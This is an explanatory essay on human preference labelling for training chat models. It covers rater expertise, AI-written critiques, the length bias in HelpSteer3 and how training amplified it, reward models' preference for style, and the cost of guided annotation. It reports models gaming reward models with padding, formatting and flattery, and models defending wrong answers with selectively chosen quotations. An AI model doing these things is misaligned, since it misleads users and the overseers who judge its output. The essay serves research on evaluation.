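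Expertise helps only if each prompt reaches someone who has it. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarises a December 2024 TechCrunch report, based on internal guidance, that Google had changed its instructions to contractors who evaluate Gemini's answers at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Google had previously told them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. It now told them not to skip prompts that need specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to someone better.

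Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters are asked to judge only what they understand.

That defence is reasonable if raters score formatting and accuracy separately, but weak if they give an overall preference. Someone who can't follow an answer about chemistry can still judge its layout, so the parts they understand may be mostly polish. If they give polish any weight, they will favour the polished answer whether or not it is right. Otherwise, their label is noise. A developer could use the note about missing knowledge to discard the accuracy judgement, but Engadget doesn't report how Google used the notes or whether the ratings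 changed.

### Sources and time

A source can replace some of an expert's knowledge, but letting raters look things up doesn't seem to be enough. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), most raters were computer science graduate students, and the questions covered subjects such as history, politics and biology. The raters could use Wikipedia, but they told the researchers they found it hard to judge correctness on unfamiliar technical topics and that experts would do better. They spent about two minutes on each pair.

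WebGPT's crowd workers had documents to check answers against. Xu and colleagues say the workers generally judged factuality by whether the documents supported a statement, which covered only part of each answer. Accurate quotations can also mislead raters. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the models sometimes defended a wrong answer with selectively chosen lines from the passage, and raters who checked such a quotation would have found it there.

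*LFQA-E* (2024), a dataset for testing automatic judges of long answers, uses a more demanding procedure. Its ten raters had training in the relevant fields and received a reference answer with each question. They first picked out the key information in the reference, then checked whether each of the two answers contained similar statements, and finally chose the more informative and complete answer. Before starting, they had to reach 90% consistency on 35 cases that the researchers had already labelled.

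With a reference to check against, finding an error is mostly a matter of careful reading, which *LongEval*'s freelancers did well. But *LongEval* had no group without the reference, so nobody knows how many more errors the reference helped raters catch. A reference can also raise f, because a true statement that it omits may look unsupported. If the reference is wrong, a rater who follows the procedure will mark down the correct answer.

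More time should help too, but none of these studies varied only the time limit. The reading task's answer key came from groups of three to five people working without a limit, so its designers evidently trusted untimed reading. In programming, even a long review can miss bugs. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's training to review code containing planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes for each review. They still caught far fewer bugs than AI models did. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors' reviews were short, then because of gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and lastly because the bugs were difficult.

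### AI-written critiques

Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT outperformed these contractors. CriticGPT is a GPT-4-class model that OpenAI trained to point out problems in an answer. To get training examples with a known fault, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors then rated different critiques of the same code, and the researchers used RLHF to make CriticGPT write critiques that people rated highly.

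Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs, which raters had already caught during ChatGPT's training. CriticGPT's critiques left out fewer serious problems but included far more trivial complaints and invented bugs. This is partly due to length, because a critique with more claims is more likely to include a real bug, but also a false one.

Contractors who received the model's critique as a draft often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as the model's and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than reviews that contractors wrote without help.

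The most relevant result for preference data comes from answers that a rater had already called "flawless". McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of these from ChatGPT's training data, most of them not about code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

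The reviewers in the 24% group saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the fourfold difference doesn't mean a fourfold gain in errors caught across the whole dataset. If CriticGPT flagged half of the "flawless" answers, reviewers would find serious problems in 12% of all the "flawless" answers. If it flagged a quarter, the figure would be 6%, the same as having a second person review everything, but with a quarter of the reviews. The paper doesn't give the share flagged. No one checked the lower ratings against a known answer either, so some of them may reflect critiques that were persuasive but wrong.

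McAleese and colleagues ran one test with known answers, and the critiques did not help significantly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The task closely resembles preference labelling, except that every pair has a right answer. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, and the critic couldn't find the bugs in the failing ones either. The critic was also an early version, without the search method that made later critiques more thorough.

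A newer critic would probably find more of those bugs, but it would have to review newer models' answers, whose errors may be harder to find. Developers should therefore repeat this test on pairs from the current model, with a control group that sees no critiques, before they give critiques to raters. Counting the bugs that a critic finds in wrong answers measures only h, whereas testing on pairs also measures how often a false complaint turns raters against the correct answer.

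## Does a model trained on guided labels still learn the bias?

A model trained on guided labels can still learn the bias, and training can make it much larger. The best-documented case is HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. Under its guideline, length should rarely affect raters' choices, yet the English answers they chose averaged 9–19% longer than those they rejected. When the researchers trained a chat model with those labels, its answers became more than three times as long.

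Nobody labelled the same answers without the guideline, so the bias might have been worse without it. But the case shows that a detailed guideline, qualified raters and several judgements per pair aren't enough to keep a model from learning to write at length.

### The HelpSteer guidelines

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for the earlier dataset. Three to five raters from the data-labelling company Scale AI scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then recorded which answer they preferred, how strongly and why. The researchers did not allow ties because they wanted raters to look harder at small differences.

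The researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.843, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and then to 0.878 once they also dropped pairs with no clear winner.

This filter removes careless labels, but it can also remove the only correct one. Suppose four raters judge a polished answer that contains a false date. Three miss the error and give the answer +1, +1 and +2, while the fourth finds it and gives −3. The filter keeps the first three ratings, so the final label favours the wrong answer and measured agreement is high.

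HelpSteer3 applied a similar procedure to about 40,000 pairs, with over 6,400 raters. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, software experience for coding questions and fluency for questions in other languages. They could search the web to check facts but could not use AI tools. Under the guideline, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* prints in full, raters rank answers by overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity, then length and complexity. In most cases length should have no direct effect, because raters should penalize padding under clarity and missing information under completeness. If two answers seem tied, raters should slightly prefer the shorter one.

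Formatting gets a much warmer welcome. Raters should generally prefer an answer that is more readable because of its paragraphs, lists or tables. "Major differences in readability and formatting" justify the strongest preference, "much better", which is also the right label when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. Correctness still comes first if the two conflict. But the strength of a label matters in training, because NVIDIA's researchers multiply each pair's loss by it:

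loss = −strength × log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

Strength runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". A pair that differs greatly in formatting can therefore count as much as one that differs by a major error, and three times as much as one that differs slightly.

The table shows the average length of the chosen and rejected answers in each part of the dataset, and the average number of headings.

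| Part of HelpSteer3 | Characters, chosen | Characters, rejected | Difference | Headings, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,803 | 1,659 | +8.7% | 0.12 / 0.04 |
| Science and maths | 1,785 | 1,614 | +10.6% | 0.26 / 0.12 |
| Code | 2,285 | 1,914 | +19.4% | 0.29 / 0.13 |
| Languages other than English | 1,130 | 1,091 | +3.6% | 0.33 / 0.09 |

Raters could have produced these gaps without breaking the rule on length, because the guideline asked them to choose the more complete answer and complete answers tend to be longer. The coding guideline also told raters to check for sufficient code comments, which probably explains some of the largest gap. Most of the gaps are small compared with the ordinary variation in length. The gap for general questions is 145 characters, about a ninth of a standard deviation.

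### How training amplified a small difference

The reward model trained on the English labels learned to reward length even when the longer answer was wrong. The researchers tested it on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which the wrong answer is a copy of a good one with an error added, sometimes by changing a single word. When both answers were concise, the reward model scored the correct one higher in 84.6% of pairs. That fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer, and to 54.9% when it also had headings, bold text and lists. The reward model trained on the other languages did about as well on concise answers, at 84.7%, but fell only to 78.3% and 76.7% in the other two tests.

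The researchers then used each reward model, and another based on HelpSteer2, to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. The table gives the average number of characters per answer on three sets of test prompts.

| Reward model used in training | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,828 | 3,020 | 3,790 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 6,920 | 10,203 | 13,133 |
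| HelpSteer3, other languages | 1,830 | 2,946 | 3,607 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2,310 | 3,558 | 4,154 |

The true increase for the English model may be even larger, because the researchers capped answers at 2,048 tokens on MT Bench and 4,096 on the other two benchmarks. At roughly four characters per token, the English model's answers averaged about 80% or more of the cap on MT Bench and WildBench, so many probably reached it.

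A small lean in the labels can grow this much because the chat model can write answers far longer than those the raters compared. Suppose the reward model adds k points for each standard deviation of extra length, and training applies a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the starting model. If training runs to completion, the final probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). If the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt follow a normal curve, the result is the same curve moved to the right by:

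shift = k / β standard deviations

HelpSteer3 sets β to 0.01. If k is 0.1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins only 52.5% of the time. With these values, the average length would eventually rise by 10 standard deviations. If a guideline halved the raters' bias, and therefore k, the average length would still rise by five standard deviations.

Real training stops well before that point, and real reward models don't keep raising scores for length indefinitely, so the formula indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. It does suggest that a guideline which removes most of a bias may not be enough if developers then optimise hard against the reward model. A stronger penalty or an earlier stop would also help, but either would limit the improvements developers want.

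The English and multilingual runs aren't directly comparable, because the English run lasted 430 steps and the multilingual one lasted 90 at a higher learning rate. The researchers had also tried the higher rate on the English run, but the model collapsed around step 140. Some of the extra length may therefore come from longer training. Longer training can't explain the gap on RM-Bench, though, because the researchers measured that gap on the reward models themselves.

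The two groups of raters worked from nearly the same guideline, so something else must have made the difference. The multilingual raters worked for another company, Translated, and judged different prompts. They also gave fewer strong preferences, which the researchers think may reflect how each company trained its raters. Any of these differences could matter, as could the languages. It is also unclear why the model trained on the multilingual labels used more headings than before but not more bold text. Headings had the widest relative gap in those labels, but the chosen answers also had 76.5% more bold text.

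The training method also matters. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2 to train an older Llama model, whose answers averaged 1,729 characters, in several ways. Direct preference optimization, which trains the chat model on the labelled pairs without a reward model, shortened answers to about 1,500 characters. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, lengthened them to 2,200. The REINFORCE model scored 57.6 on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers and a statistical adjustment removes the effect of length. The models trained directly on the pairs scored about 41, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the extra text was meaningful. In one example, only the REINFORCE model correctly counted the letter r in "strawberry", which it did by listing every letter.

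*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had made over fine-tuning on example answers. A higher benchmark score after RLHF is therefore weak evidence that the answers have become more accurate. The English HelpSteer3 model's Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0, but the judge was an AI, and AI judges may also give long answers higher scores.

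One published example shows what the extra length can contain. The prompt asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a text format for music. The starting model gave a tune with a short explanation, while the English HelpSteer3 model added a guide to the notation, a list of software and five tips for composers. The researchers reasonably argue that beginners would find this useful and other users can skip it. But the added explanation wrongly calls "A4" a whole note after setting the default note to an eighth, which makes "A4" a half note. A rater who doesn't read music would probably miss the error and see only a more thorough answer.

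### Do reward models like style more than people do?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used counterfactual pairs to compare reward models' preferences with people's. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

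Three people judged each pair. Crowd workers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because those questions were about language research. The crowd workers had passed a test for AI tasks and had to justify each choice, but they were not told to ignore style.

The paper uses two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the majority of people choose differently

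Skew and miscalibration are both necessary measures. Suppose people choose the longer answer in three of ten pairs, and the model chooses it in three different pairs. People and the model both have a skew of 30%, but they disagree on six pairs, so miscalibration is 60%.

Four open reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, compared with 33.7% for people. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. Across all the features, models and people disagreed in 39.4% of cases. In the paper, the size of each difference in style had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so the reward model tended to favour features that people slightly avoided.

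Lists are a large exception to that average. People chose the version with lists about as often as the reward models did, which was close to 90% of the time, but they disliked jargon and long rewrites. The −0.12 is therefore not evidence that people don't care about style.

The result for length is also less certain than it looks. In the paper's example, the longer version adds facts about jogging and cortisol and has stiffer wording, so people may have disliked the wording rather than the length. They also barely agreed with each other. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so it can't fall below 66.7%. For length it was 71.9%, which means about 16% of the votes were unanimous. With labels this noisy, no model could get close to zero miscalibration. A model that always chose the shorter answer would still disagree with people 33.7%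 of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the models' preferences to their training data, a collection called Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 pairs supposedly labeled by people, an answer won 65.5% of the time when only it had a list, and 54.4% of the time when only it had jargon. They conclude that training magnifies slight preferences in human labels.

However, people probably made only a small part of those labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* lists four of Skywork's sources: HelpSteer2, Magpie, OffsetBias and WildGuard. Researchers generated Magpie's text with language models, and Wang and colleagues note that OffsetBias includes GPT-4's judgements. HelpSteer2 had roughly 10,000 pairs before filtering, and Skywork has about 80,000, going by its name. If HelpSteer2 is the only source with human labels, people made at most an eighth of the labels.

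The comparison on counterfactual pairs is still valid because people judged those pairs. It is good evidence that popular reward models reward style in ways that people don't, but poor evidence that they learned this from human raters, since they may have learned it from other AI models. In the same study, AI judges chose the flattering answer in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. Better guidelines for human raters would not correct labels that came from AI models.

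### When human labels reduced the reward for eloquence

More human data can also push a reward model the other way. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of a small open reward model. The earlier version was trained on synthetic data and on comparisons of web answers and summaries, and the later one was also trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text in HH-RLHF for 19 features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to a text's score.

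After the extra training, the points for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but remained substantial, while those for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. If a difference in scores represents log odds, as in a standard reward model, the eloquent one of two otherwise equal texts would have won 80% of the time before the extra training and 69% after it.

The study can't establish that human judgement corrects for eloquence. HH-RLHF's raters had little guidance on style, so a guideline didn't cause the fall. Many of its conversations involve dangerous requests, where a plain refusal may be better than an eloquent answer, and the model may just have learned to put safety first. The regression also depends on how GPT-4 Turbo labelled eloquence, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when they used another model.

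In a further test, a language model rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different tone. The share of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in how positive a text sounded significantly affected whether the reward model's preference reversed, but changes in eloquence did not.

### Corrections after the labels are in

Developers can also leave the labels as they are and correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by training it on 500 to 1,000 extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted style was rejected. For jargon, for example, they took existing pairs in which neither answer had much of it and had GPT-4o add some to the rejected answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

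The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

All of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration on the other three features rose by an average of 1.7 points, though none of those changes is statistically significant. Training weakened the reward models' preference for every feature, which overcorrected for lists because the models' preference for them had already matched people's.

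If the unwanted style is sometimes useful, this method lowers quality, because the styled answer loses in every new pair. A developer could add pairs in which the longer or better-formatted answer should win. Bharadwaj and colleagues added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to the training data for lists, but that wasn't enough to prevent the overcorrection.

Arena's style control is a statistical correction. Suppose two models, Florid and Plain, are compared in 500 votes.

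| Longer answer | Votes | Florid's wins | Share | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florid's | 400 | 240 | 60% | 0.405 |
| Plain's | 100 | 30 | 30% | −0.847 |

Florid wins 270 of the 500 votes, or 54%, and so ranks first. To separate length from the rest, let x be +1 when Florid's answer is longer and −1 when Plain's is, and fit this equation:

log odds that Florid wins = s + k × x

Here s is Florid's advantage apart from length, and k is the effect of length. The two rows of the table give two equations:

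s + k = 0.405

s − k = −0.847

Adding them gives 2s = −0.442, so s is −0.221 and k is 0.626. If the two answers were equally long, x would be 0 and Florid would win with probability σ(−0.221), or about 44.5%, so Plain now ranks first. Arena's regression makes the same adjustment for many models and several style features at once.

Whether the new ranking is better depends on why the longer answers won. Suppose an expert checks all 1,000 answers and finds that voters ignored length and picked the more accurate answer every time. Then Florid was more accurate in 54% of the pairs, and the correction has put the worse model first. The votes would be the same if voters had favored length, so the regression can't distinguish the two cases.

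*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea inside a reward model. The reward model produces two scores and learns to predict raters' choices from both together. Training pushes one score to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it. The developer discards the length score before reinforcement learning, so padding raises the chat model's reward much less.

Correcting a score for length also removes some information about quality, and the amount depends on how strongly length and quality are correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the best possible score that is uncorrelated with length has a correlation with quality of √(1 − ρ²). When ρ is 0.3, that is 0.95, so little is lost. When ρ is 0.8, as it might be for requests where a good answer has to cover many points, it is only 0.60. The main advantage of guidelines over these corrections is that a rater with a good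 guideline can do better on such requests, because they can see whether the extra paragraphs answer the question. The corrections, however, are easy to adjust and work on labels that already exist.

None of these methods can restore information that the raters never supplied. Suppose voters miss every error and choose the longer answer 60% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The log odds in the two rows become 0.405 and −0.405, so s is 0. Style control then rates the models as tied, even if Plain is always right and Florid is always wrong. A length-separated reward model has the same problem, because nothing in the labels favours the correct answer once the effect of length is removed.

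Extra training pairs can make the reward model worse if raters missed factual errors. If a rater chose an answer with the wrong year over a correct one, the new pair keeps that choice and adds jargon to the correct answer. The reward model then learns to penalize jargon, but also to favor the wrong year. A developer who suspects many missed errors needs to have someone recheck the facts before making any of these corrections.

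## What do such guidelines cost at scale?

Paying raters for 100,000 quick comparisons costs between $140,000 and $450,000. Asking them to check facts could quadruple that, and training, audits and revisions could add about another third. Apart from the expense, telling raters to discount style may override what readers want.

### The price of one comparison

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) timed guided comparisons for *HREF*, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. They gave 16 English-speaking graduates a checklist of qualities to judge and two worked examples. Each judgement took about 180 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds. At the $16 an hour they paid, the average judgement cost about 80 cents.

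Pay can be much higher. For Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report hourly rates from $28 to $90, depending on the rater's country and education. Combining those rates with HREF's timing gives the cost of 100,000 comparisons:

100,000 × 3 minutes = 5,000 hours

5,000 hours × $28 to $90 = $140,000 to $450,000

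Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that GlobalLogic paid Google's raters in the US $16 to $21 an hour. At those rates, the same work would cost $80,000 to $105,000.

Three minutes leaves little time to look anything up. If fact-checking raises the average to 12 minutes, the job takes 20,000 hours and costs $560,000 to $1.8 million. The 12-minute figure is an assumption, but it is plausible. Comparisons took about 10 minutes each in *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's project on answers with cited sources, and at that rate the total would be $467,000 to $1.5 million. The specialists in Xu and colleagues' study spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, but Hosking and colleagues only doubled the pay per pair when they added error checks.

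A developer could save money by checking facts only where they matter, since some requests, such as one for a poem, may contain nothing to look up. If 30% of pairs need the full 12 minutes and the rest need three, the average falls to 5.7 minutes and the total cost to between $266,000 and $855,000. However, someone has to choose the 30%, and they may leave out an answer that looks safe but contains an error.

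Ranking several answers to the same prompt also makes fact-checking cheaper. A rater who ranks K answers has to check K of them, and the ranking contains K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, so the number of answers to check per label is:

K ÷ [K × (K − 1) / 2] = 2 / (K − 1)

Annotators check two responses per label for an ordinary pair, but only 0.67 per label for a ranking of four, which yields six labels. However, one missed error can affect three of those six labels. If variety matters more than the number of labels, the same budget would be better spent on more prompts.

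### More raters or more pairs

Asking several people to judge each pair multiplies the cost again. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could label more comparisons. Where they had enough overlapping labels, the majority choice of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, versus 72% for a single rater.

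The five-point gain from tripling the spending may understate the real improvement, because the researchers' own choices were noisy too. Suppose that raters and researchers each pick the worse summary 17% of the time, independently. A rater and a researcher would then agree on 72% of comparisons, and a majority of three raters would agree with a researcher on 78%, close to what Stiennon and colleagues found. Under these assumptions, the majority would be right 92% of the time and a single rater 83%, so the real gain could be nearly twice the measured one.

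That gain depends on raters making different mistakes. If polish misleads most of them in the same direction, adding raters can make the result worse. The table compares four quick judgements with one 12-minute judgement, which costs the same, and gives the chance that the correct answer wins. It assumes that raters have an accuracy weight of 1.2 and no style weight, and that quick raters notice 20% of hidden errors while a fact-checker notices 60%. A coin toss settles tied votes.

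| Kind of error | One quick rater | Four quick raters | One fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees it | 77% | 86% | 77% |
| Hidden, and raters who miss it choose at random | 55% | 58% | 66% |
| Hidden, and polish misleads raters who miss it | 46% | 44% | 61% |

Money is better spent on extra raters when people can see the errors but apply the guideline inconsistently, and on checking when they can't see the errors. A fourth rater adds no accuracy in a simple majority vote, because a panel of four that breaks ties by coin toss is exactly as accurate as a panel of three.

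A related question is whether to spend a fixed number of judgements on more pairs or on more raters per pair. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. The uncertainty comes partly from which pairs happen to be in the sample and partly from which raters judge them. With N pairs and K raters per pair, the variance of the estimate is roughly:

pair variance / N + rater variance / (N × K)

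For estimating an average on a fixed budget, rating more pairs is better than collecting more ratings per pair. If the variance between pairs and the variance between raters on the same pair are both 1, and the budget is 1,000 judgements, then one rater for each of 1,000 pairs gives an estimate with a variance of 0.002. Four raters for each of 250 pairs give 0.005, because the rater part stays at 0.001 while the pair part rises from 0.001 to 0.004.

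*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this trade-off with a simulator fitted to five sets of human ratings, covering toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. The simulator generated ratings for humans and for two models, one that matched the human pattern and one that deviated from it by a controlled amount. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500 to see which combinations reliably identified the better model.

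The best combination of items and raters per item depended on the measure. For scoring models on agreement with the most common human answer, one or two raters per item were enough on four of the five datasets. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time with 2,500 comments rated once each, but only 56% with 100 comments rated 25 times each. For comparing the full spread of human answers, the smallest adequate budgets used 40 to 240 raters per item.

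Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the study for a wider audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*, saying that three to five raters are often too few and that more than ten may be necessary. That is good advice for measuring the range of opinion, but not for every preference dataset. A developer who wants labels to follow one rule is closer to the case where one or two raters were enough. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

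In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters for the chatbot-safety data rose from 40 to 100 on one measure when the simulation tracked each rater's habits across items. These findings concern evaluating models rather than training them, and Pandita and colleagues say they could not afford to test their results on newly collected ratings.

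### Tests, training, audits and revisions

Entry tests are cheap. Lyu and colleagues gave 50 people a ten-pair test and hired 16. If each pair took three minutes at the usual pay, testing cost about $400, or $25 for each person hired. But they chose pairs that were easy to tell apart, so the test mainly identified people who paid attention. A test for hidden errors would take longer, and fewer people would pass.

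Total training time depends heavily on how many comparisons each rater makes. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take about 1,500 people, and giving them all an eight-hour course would take 12,000 hours, more than twice the time spent on quick labelling itself. If 50 people made 2,000 comparisons each, the same course would take only 400 hours. Serious training is therefore more practical with a small, stable group, but the labels then depend more on a few people's tastes. For WebGPT, the five busiest contractors supplied about half of the data.

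WebGPT's researchers gave prospective contractors a paid trial of a few hours. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every rater do the same ones to measure agreement. At 10 minutes each, these comparisons would take each rater nearly 17 hours.

The wording of an audit plan can greatly affect its price. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI's researchers say they generally shared 5% of tasks between 10 raters to check agreement. If a developer sends 5% of all distinct pairs to 10 people, the number of judgements rises by 45%. If instead 5% of each rater's own work consists of shared pairs, the increase is just under 5%. Either way, some of the shared pairs should have answers that an expert has already checked.

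*Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing models' fairness, shows how developers can reduce audits safely. It allows a smaller sample of one class of answers once raters reach an agreed level of consistency. It also fixes the budget for human judgements before the test questions are final, then cuts the number of questions to fit, which reduces the risk of running out of money for checking partway through the project.

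When a guideline changes, the old labels may no longer match it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most projects don't record which rule a rater relied on for each label, and proposes recording it. Suppose a developer rewrites a rule that raters relied on for 8% of 100,000 quick comparisons. With a record, raters can redo those 8,000 comparisons in 400 hours, whereas finding the affected labels without one could take up to 5,000 hours, as long as redoing all 100,000. If recording a rule takes 15 seconds, it adds about 417 hours, and a single revision could easily save more time than that. However, raters may name a rule that didn't really guide them, and the new rule may affect pairs where nobody cited the old one.

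The next table combines these items into a budget for 100,000 fact-checked comparisons by 200 raters. All the quantities except the hourly rates are assumptions that a developer should replace.

| Item | Hours | At $28 an hour | At $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 12-minute judgement per pair | 20,000 | $560,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Ten hours of tests and training per rater | 2,000 | $56,000 | $180,000 |
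| A second judgement for 10% of pairs | 2,000 | $56,000 | $180,000 |
| One revision, with two hours' retraining per rater and 10% of pairs relabelled | 2,400 | $67,200 | $216,000 |
| Total | 26,400 | $739,200 | $2,376,000 |

This is more than five times the 5,000 hours needed for quick comparisons, and it leaves out the vendor's fee, software and the experts who write the guideline. Three fact-checked judgements per pair would add 40,000 hours. A large AI company could afford that, but most university groups couldn't, which is one reason they turn to much cheaper AI judges.

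### Deadlines, long guidelines and drift

A short time limit can make an instruction to check facts impossible to follow. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a report in which a GlobalLogic rater said her limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Reading two such responses at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, so the new limit would cut the time left for checking by more than half, from 26 minutes to 11.

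An earlier Google guideline required little fact-checking. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, Bloomberg found that people rating answers from Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes. In some cases they were supposed to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, without a "rigorous fact check". These reports are good evidence about working conditions, but they don't measure how the deadlines affected the labels.

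Paying raters per task creates the same pressure, even without a deadline. If a developer pays $5.60 for a 12-minute comparison, a careful rater earns $28 an hour, while one who skips checking and finishes in three minutes earns $112. OpenAI paid its raters by the hour in both WebGPT and the summarisation project. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but it rewards slow work.

Long guidelines take time as well. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) note that raters may need extra training to apply complex guidelines, and enough time on each item to consult them. They mention a leaked guideline for Facebook's moderators that ran to 300 pages. At two minutes a page, 200 raters would need 2,000 hours to read it once.

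There seems to be little published evidence on drift, a gradual change in how raters apply the same guideline. Boredom is a plausible cause. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed 19 of their raters, and most enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, but some found the work repetitive. A developer can look for drift by including pairs that experts have already checked among those the raters compare. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 77% to 70% takes about 620 judgements of checked pairs in each period, or more if a few raters supply most of them. If 2% of 100,000 comparisons used checked pairs, that would be enough for three periods.

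### One standard or many opinions

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways to collect subjective labels. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and researchers treat the differences between them as information. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply the one view set out in the guideline, whether or not they share it. Telling raters to put accuracy above polish is prescriptive.

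Their experiment is strong evidence that a detailed guideline can change labels. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, and everyone judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

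The short definition did not improve agreement, so a sentence such as "prefer accurate answers" may not help much either. The third group's high kappa means that its members didn't agree merely because one label was common. But as in the delivery game, the raters could see everything they needed, so the result is more relevant to reducing the style weight than to finding errors. High agreement also doesn't show that a rule is good.

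Community Alignment made the opposite choice and told raters, in a guideline headed "Personal Opinion Only", to ignore what the company or other people might value. Raters still had to complete ten training conversations, some with attention tests in which only one answer was relevant, and explain some of their choices. Auditors reviewed samples of these explanations, and the project removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed checks.

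Raters were asked for their opinions because people differ. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that people within each country varied widely in the values they wanted answers to express. The English answers of 21 chat models matched only 41% of these preferences. A prescriptive guideline would have hidden that variation. Even this dataset leaves out people who couldn't read the instructions in English.

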